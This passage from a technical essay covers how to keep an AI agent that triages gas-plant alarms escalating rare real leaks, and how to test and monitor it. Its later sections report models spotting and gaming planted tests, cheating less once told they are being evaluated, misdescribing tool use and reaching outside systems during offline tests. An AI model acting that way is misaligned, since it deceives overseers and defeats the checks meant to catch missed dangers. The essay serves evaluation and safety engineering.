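Without replay, both models refused fewer requests, harmful and harmless alike, as they would with a higher threshold for refusing. Supervised replay made Mistral refuse many more of both than it had before training. It may also have improved the model's ability to tell them apart. By a rough signal detection calculation that treats refusals as alarms, Mistral's sensitivity rose from 1.1 standard deviations before training to 1.9 after supervised replay. Distillation changed each model's behavior little, so Mistral still carried out almost half of the harmful requests. Distillation would suit a plant whose agent was already careful.

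Scores on the ordinary tasks were similar under every method, so engineers who checked only those scores would have missed these changes. In two of the task orders, when the researchers made half of the stored requests harmless, Mistral refused harmless requests less often, by 11 to 15 percentage points, but carried out harmful ones more often, by 1 to 6 points. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that replay and related methods reduced the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless queries. All these tests concern dangerous requests, and an agent might forget how to recognise a leak in sensor logs at a different rate.

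### Plant realistic events

A planted event puts a dangerous-looking case into the agent's live work. At the gas plant, a technician could release a little test gas at a sensor, or a program could feed a recorded leak into the alarm stream. The agent gets feedback afterwards on what the case was, even if it dismissed it, and the next round of training includes some confirmed leaks. Probe trials helped people in a similar way, but the argument for planting events in an agent's work goes beyond that evidence.

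Planted leaks distort the base rate. One planted leak a day among 100 ordinary alarms raises the apparent share of real alarms from 0.01% to about 1%. An agent that learned this rate would estimate the chance that an alarm during welding is real at about 100 in a million and escalate it needlessly. Engineers should leave planted cases out of the base rate or correct for them. They also have to make sure that a test doesn't hide a real leak. If gas escapes during a test and the system announces that the alarm was planted, the operator will ignore the leak.

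Planted events, like the probes in the letter searches, may help only with dangers that resemble them, so an agent trained on planted valve leaks may learn only about valve leaks. Engineers can widen the range of events by using accidents from other plants, and by varying the wind, the welding and the state of the second detector independently so that no single detail reveals a leak. These methods still don't cover dangers that nobody has imagined.

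An agent may also learn to recognise the planted events. If every planted leak starts on the hour, or lacks the small gaps found in real logs, the agent can earn a perfect record by escalating alarms with those marks, and may catch no more real leaks than before. Researchers who build test datasets face the same problem. Sharma and colleagues generated their cases from templates, and a small classifier trained on other cases from the same generators answered every email and ticket question correctly, including those that Jev often got wrong. Iqbal and colleagues found that one way of choosing answer options revealed the correct one. On one dataset, a classifier that saw only the options picked correctly 97.6% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so they chose the options differently.

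Engineers can run a similar check on planted events by training a separate classifier to tell planted alarms from ordinary ones using only details that shouldn't matter, such as timing and formatting. If it succeeds, they would change the planted events. Test gas should leave fewer such clues than an edited log, because the signal passes through the real equipment. But even if the classifier fails, a language model may notice other clues, for example that nobody filed a repair order after the last "leak", and take more care whenever it suspects a test.

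### Limit what benign feedback can change

Stored feedback can mislead an agent even without an attacker or an obvious mistake. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a case in which every memory operation worked, but the accumulated history led the agent to retrieve the wrong information for a harmless request. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that stores a user's report that caffeine relieved a headache. That remedy could be bad advice for someone else.

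Suppose sensor B goes off, and the operator finds no gas and attributes the alarm to contractors welding nearby. A bad memory entry for the agent would be "Sensor B alarms are false. Do not escalate." A better one records the cause of this alarm, which alarms the entry applies to, and when the entry expires.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Sensor B alarm, 3 March, 9:40; operator checked the area and found no gas |
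| Cause | Probably fumes from welding 10 metres away |
| Applies to | Sensor B, while a welding permit is open for that area |
| Does not apply if | The second detector fires, line pressure drops or anyone is digging |
| Permitted effect | Use the plant's measured leak rate for alarms during welding; no change to costs or threshold |
| Expires | 3 March, 17:00, or earlier if the permit closes or anyone repairs or replaces sensor B |

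The two entries lead to different decisions on later alarms from sensor B.

| Later alarm | Bad entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same welding job, nothing else unusual | Dismiss | Dismiss (1 in a million) |
| Next day, no welding | Dismiss | Escalate (100 in a million) |
| Welding, and the second detector fires | Dismiss | Escalate (about 100 in a million) |
| Contractors digging beside the gas line | Dismiss | Escalate (too few past cases to justify dismissal) |

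We can't tell from one report how much welding lowers the chance of a leak, so the better entry refers to the plant's measured rate. That entry also expires when the equipment changes, which would have helped at the DuPont plant.

Careful wording may not be enough, because a note's effect can be hard to predict from its wording, as in *The Memory Trap*. A program should therefore check each note's scope and expiry and show the agent only the notes that apply. *ExpGuard* (2026) similarly stores each lesson with its source, its version and evidence of its reliability, and estimates the risk of using it on the current task before it can enter the agent's context. However, *ExpGuard* is meant to stop corrupted experience, and an accurate report of a false alarm can still mislead the agent.

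When entries expire, operators will see some familiar false alarms again, and they may start renewing entries out of habit. The recorded cause may also be wrong, for example if a small leak began during the welding and the operator blamed the fumes for the alarm.

Some signals should reach a person whatever the agent has learned. The gas plant could keep a list of them, which might include two detectors firing together, an alarm that coincides with a drop in line pressure, and a detector that stops reporting. Ordinary software would apply the list before the agent saw the case. If 1% of the plant's 100 daily alarms involve two detectors firing together and 2% coincide with a pressure drop, those two entries would send the operator about three cases a day, or 15 minutes of work. The fixed rules in Canale's simulation offer some support for such lists.

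After each incident, somebody will want to add to the list of signals that the agent must always send to the operator, but a list that covered half of all alarms would flood the operator again. A signal belongs on the list if the agent is unlikely ever to have enough evidence to dismiss it. For example, when two detectors fire together, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 100, so to dismiss the signal the agent would need evidence about 2,500 times more likely with a false alarm than with a leak. Operators shouldn't be able to remove a signal by telling the agent to stop sending such cases. Even a well-kept list will omit dangers that nobody foresaw.

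### Which routes each method protects

The table compares the methods by where benign feedback can lodge.

| Method | Context | Written memory | Weights | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cost rule | Protects the costs, not the probability | Same | Same | Mathematical proof; tests show that poor probabilities defeat it |
| Resampling | No | No | Yes, if the data contain leaks | Mathematical proof |
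| Replay | No | Partly | Yes | Experiments on games and harmful requests |
| Planted events | Partly | Partly | Yes, if training includes them | Argument, plus experiments with people |
| Scoped, expiring feedback | No | Yes | Only if training keeps the scope | Argument alone |
| Always-escalate list | Yes, for listed signals | Same | Same | Argument, plus one simulation |

The stored refusals that Zhao and colleagues tested are the counterpart of replay in written memory. The current context is the least protected, because operators' replies stay in the conversation however carefully the plant writes its memory entries. The plant could start a fresh session for each alarm and supply only the relevant entries, along with other recent alarms from the same area so the agent can still notice when several detectors fire in turn. This remedy is also supported only by argument.

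## How to evaluate escalation when real events are rare

Several of these safeguards are supported only by argument, so a plant's engineers would have to test whether their own agent still escalates leaks after months of feedback that alarms were false. Accuracy is useless for this test because an agent that dismissed every alarm would be 99.99% accurate. Engineers need measures that account for how rare leaks are and how serious a missed leak is.

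### What each measure rewards

Recall is the share of real leaks that the agent escalates, and precision is the share of its escalations that are real. The table compares four policies at the gas plant on both measures. The plant's costs and error rates are the same as before, and each extra detector log costs $1 to read.

| Policy | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False alarms sent to the operator | Cost per alarm |
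|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every alarm | 99.99% | 0% | None | 0 a day | $500 |
| Escalate every alarm | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 100 a day | $20 |
| Escalate if a second detector fired | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1 a day | $6.20 |
| Escalate if a second and a third fired | 99.99% | 98% | 49.5% | 1 every 100 days | $10.96 |

The most expensive policy ties for the highest accuracy. Choosing by recall alone would mean escalating everything. Waiting for three detectors gives the highest precision, but it costs 77% more than waiting for two because it misses twice as many leaks.

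Expected cost combines the two kinds of error. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless alarms that the agent escalates, then

cost per alarm = b(1 − r)L + [br + (1 − b)f]C + cost of checks.

At the plant, catching one percentage point more of the leaks is worth $5 per alarm, while escalating one percentage point more of the harmless alarms costs 20 cents per alarm. An agent that catches one percentage point more of the leaks is therefore better as long as it escalates less than 25 percentage points more of the harmless alarms.

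If the costs are in dispute, engineers can compare agents by their recall at a fixed number of false alarms. They would set each agent's threshold so that it sends the operator, say, one false alarm a day, then count the leaks it catches. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, an agent with a sensitivity of 3 standard deviations would catch 75% of leaks at that setting, and one with a sensitivity of 4 would catch 95%. Each agent must give every alarm a score or a probability, because a yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust.

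A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. It shows how many more false alarms the agent raises to catch the last few leaks. For the agent with a sensitivity of 4, raising recall from 95% to 99% lowers precision from 0.9% to 0.2% and increases false alarms from one a day to nearly five. The higher recall is still worthwhile because, per alarm handled, the extra false alarms cost about 74 cents and the extra leaks caught save about $18.

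### Why a test set with 50% leaks misleads

A test set with equal numbers of leaks and harmless alarms is quick to build, and it gives a false picture of precision. An agent that escalates whenever a second detector fired has a precision of 99% on such a set and 1% at the plant. Bayes' rule gives the figure for the plant:

precision = br / [br + (1 − b)f],

using the plant's base rate for b. They have to recalculate every point on a precision-recall curve in the same way.

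Adding the true costs to a balanced test makes it more misleading. With half the cases real and $5 million charged for each miss, the agent that waits for a second detector costs about $25,000 per case, compared with $20 for an agent that escalates everything. The agent that escalates everything would win the test, even though it costs more than three times as much as the other agent at the plant. Leaks are 5,000 times as common in the test as in the plant's alarms, so the test gives misses far too much weight.

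A balanced set is still a good way to measure r and f, as long as engineers then apply the plant's own base rate and the mix of test cases doesn't change how the agent behaves. An agent that handles 600 test cases in one session may notice that half of them are leaks and become more cautious than it would be at the plant. Engineers can avoid this by giving each case to a fresh copy of the agent, or by placing a few cases in a long stream of ordinary alarms.

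### A test of what benign feedback changes

The following protocol is a proposal for the experiment that still appears to be missing. It combines methods from the studies described earlier.

1. Tell every copy of the agent the plant's costs and its leak rate, taken from records at many similar plants. A thousand false alarms in a row should then barely change the agent's estimate.
2. Save the agent's state and measure its decisions on all the test cases before it receives any feedback.
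3. Starting from the saved state, give separate copies 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 accurate reports that an alarm from sensor B was false. Fill the shorter histories with neutral plant messages, so that every copy reads the same amount of text.
4. Present matched pairs of real and harmless cases. Both members of a pair might be an alarm from sensor B at the same hour and in the same words. In the harmless case, the second detector's log shows that it was working and silent. In the real case, the log shows that it fired.
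5. Restore the copy after each case, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

The agent should have to open the log itself, because it may have learned to stop looking. The reports should include only the fact that the alarms were false, because an instruction to stop sending alarms would give the agent a legitimate reason to dismiss some cases.

Engineers would vary three features of the test.

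| Feature | Versions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A small leak outdoors; a large leak beside a furnace | Does the agent escalate on weaker evidence when a miss would do more harm? |
| Resemblance to past false alarms | Sensor B during welding; sensor B with nobody working nearby; a different sensor | How far does the lesson spread? |
| Route of learning | Reports in the context; the agent's own notes; retrained weights | Where does the lesson lodge? |

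With four amounts of feedback, there are 72 combinations, and testing 300 pairs in each would take 43,200 decisions. A plant might therefore begin with only two amounts, 0 and 1,000 reports. It should also repeat the feedback stage several times with different histories. Miss rates varied widely between Canale's training runs, so results from one retrained copy, even on hundreds of cases, are weak evidence of how often the next copy will miss.

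### Telling a raised threshold from lost sensitivity

Suppose the agent escalated 95% of real cases before the feedback and 80% afterwards. The harmless cases show what went wrong. Let H be the share of real cases that the agent escalates and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −z(F).

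| | Real cases escalated | Harmless cases escalated | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | 0.84 |
| After, with a raised threshold | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| After, with lost sensitivity | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.84 |

Engineers can correct a raised escalation threshold by lowering it, but they can restore lost sensitivity only by getting the agent to examine the evidence it has stopped checking. The record of its searches may show what that evidence is, such as a second detector's log that it no longer opens.

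Some changes after feedback are improvements. An agent that learns what welding fumes look like should escalate fewer harmless cases while catching as many leaks as before. This would appear as a rise in sensitivity. Engineers should also ask each copy of the agent to estimate the probability of a leak. If the estimate stays the same but the agent dismisses more cases, the feedback has made it less willing to escalate.

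The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. If the agent gives probabilities, engineers can check this assumption by calculating H and F at many thresholds. When an agent escalates all the real cases, z(H) is infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number escalated and 1 to the total, which turns 300 out of 300 into 300.5 out of 301.

### How many planted events the test needs

If the agent misses none of 300 planted leaks, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. One miss raises the upper bound to 1.6%, and three misses raise it to 2.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require a test with 3,000 planted leaks and no misses.

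The plant's ordinary alarms could not supply these cases. If 1 alarm in 10,000 is real, collecting 300 leaks would take about 3 million alarms, or 82 years at 100 alarms a day. Engineers can take the harmless cases from the plant's own records, which have plenty of them.

Detecting a change takes more cases than setting a bound. If feedback lowered recall from 95% to 85%, a comparison of two groups with about 140 real cases each would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A drop from 95% to 90% would require about 430 cases in each group. Using the same cases in both groups usually reduces the number needed.

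The calculations also assume that the planted leaks are independent. If engineers write ten scenarios and produce 30 variants of each, the agent may handle all the variants of a scenario alike. In the worst case, the test effectively contains ten independent events instead of 300, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below 26%. Many different scenarios are therefore more useful than many variants of a few. Some kinds of leak should also be absent from the agent's training, as ten types of attack were in Canale's experiment.

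### Failures too rare for planted events

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that escalates a leak today may dismiss an identical one tomorrow. Three hundred planted events will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in a million runs. Adding more runs soon becomes impractical, because measuring a one-in-a-billion failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion runs.

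Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers alter the model so that the failure becomes common, run the altered model, and correct for the alteration afterwards. If p(y) is the chance that the original model produces an output y, and q(y) is the chance that the altered one does, then over N runs

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over all outputs that are failures.

Suppose the altered agent dismisses a particular leak in one run out of ten, and each of those failing outputs is 100,000 times as likely as it was in the original agent. In 1,000 runs, the altered agent fails about 100 times. Each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the original agent's estimated failure rate is one in a million. Random audits of dismissed alarms use the same weighting.

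The method goes wrong when the altered model makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose the agent is equally likely to dismiss a real leak because it searches the log for the wrong hour or because it assumes that sensor B is faulty. If the alteration increases only the wrong-hour searches, 1,000 runs will almost always give half the true rate. Very occasionally, a sensor B failure will appear in the sample, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

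*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Columbia Business School, presents a method for finding a suitable alteration automatically. The method adjusts the model's weights to raise a score related to the failure, such as the probability of a particular word. It also penalizes departures from the original model, which discourages the altered model from settling on a few easy ways to fail. During training, the program strengthens or relaxes this penalty according to how uneven the correction weights are.

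Tests of the method covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the appearance of a single word or word fragment, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This precision is crude, but it is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million failure.

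The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. A missed leak is harder to define than the appearance of a word, and an agent's investigation is much longer than the study's outputs of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The models were also far smaller than those that run current agents. A plant would need access to its model's weights, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide. Each estimate applies to one fixed input, so a low failure rate on one leak does not establish a low rate on others.

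Another method accounts for variation between inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a given behaviour. The largest probabilities they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Suppose the agent's highest chance of dismissing any one leak is 1 in 10,000 among 30 planted leaks, 1 in 1,000 among 300, and 1 in 100 among 3,000. If the trend continued, the highest chance among 30,000 leaks would be 1 in 10.

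Such a forecast assumes that future leaks will resemble the tested ones. If every planted leak comes from a valve, the trend gives no information about leaks from pipes that contractors break. The two methods can also be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the small probabilities from which Jones and colleagues extrapolate.

### Agents that suspect a test

All of these measurements are less useful if the agent behaves differently in a test than at work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of new models. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's findings.

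A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) asks developers to measure whether noticing the test changes what the model does. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

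The evidence on how agents' behavior changes when they know they are being tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated objective was correct.

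Another model did behave differently when told that a task was a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Adding one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

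An agent that suspects a safety test may escalate planted leaks that it would dismiss during real work. If it thinks the test measures whether it wastes the operator's time, it may dismiss leaks that it would normally escalate. Engineers can measure these effects by running the protocol without mentioning a test, then telling the agent that it is being tested, and then also giving it a correct or incorrect purpose for the test. They can also compare harmless test cases with similar live alarms. If the agent escalates 20% of the test cases but only 5% of the live ones, its recall on planted leaks probably overstates its recall on real ones.

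Replaying real work makes tests harder for a model to recognise. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model replace it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests. A plant could replay last month's alarms to a new version of its agent.

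The replay also has to return results for searches that the old agent never made. OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the tools that its coding agents call. At first, a program could usually distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. After the engineers gave the simulating model the original files and a database of past tool responses, the program did no better than chance.

Replay alone reveals few missed leaks. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At the gas plant, an agent that missed 5% of leaks would miss one in every 200,000 alarms, which is right at that limit. Engineers would therefore have to insert recorded leaks into the replayed stream and make sure they match the surrounding logs.

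### What monitoring after release adds

Once the agent is at work, engineers can check whether the tests predicted its behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method, reports such a check. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues committed to their forecasts, then ran the same measurements on real traffic after release. Their typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Differences between the simulated and real environments seem to have caused most of that error, so a plant should check its simulated detectors as carefully as its agent.

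Monitoring can also find failures that no test anticipated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

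A gas plant could use the same two stages. A simple program would flag every dismissed alarm that preceded an unexplained loss of gas, a pipe repair or a high reading on an air monitor, and a reviewer would examine them. This would find real misses much sooner than random audits, though only after the gas had escaped. It would overlook any leak that left none of these signs, so the plant would still need some random audits to estimate its miss rate.

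The reviewer should rely more on such physical evidence than on the agent's account of its decision. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026, the technical report behind AISI's article).

Engineers should also repeat the planted test as feedback accumulates, because behaviour can change abruptly, as it did in Shao and colleagues' customer service agent. They should retest after a set number of benign reports and whenever someone retrains the agent or replaces its model. Each round needs some new scenarios that the agent cannot recognise from past tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) pairs fixed tests and monitoring with adversarial auditing, in which testers look for failures. At the plant, those testers would try to construct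 a scenario in which the agent dismisses a real leak.
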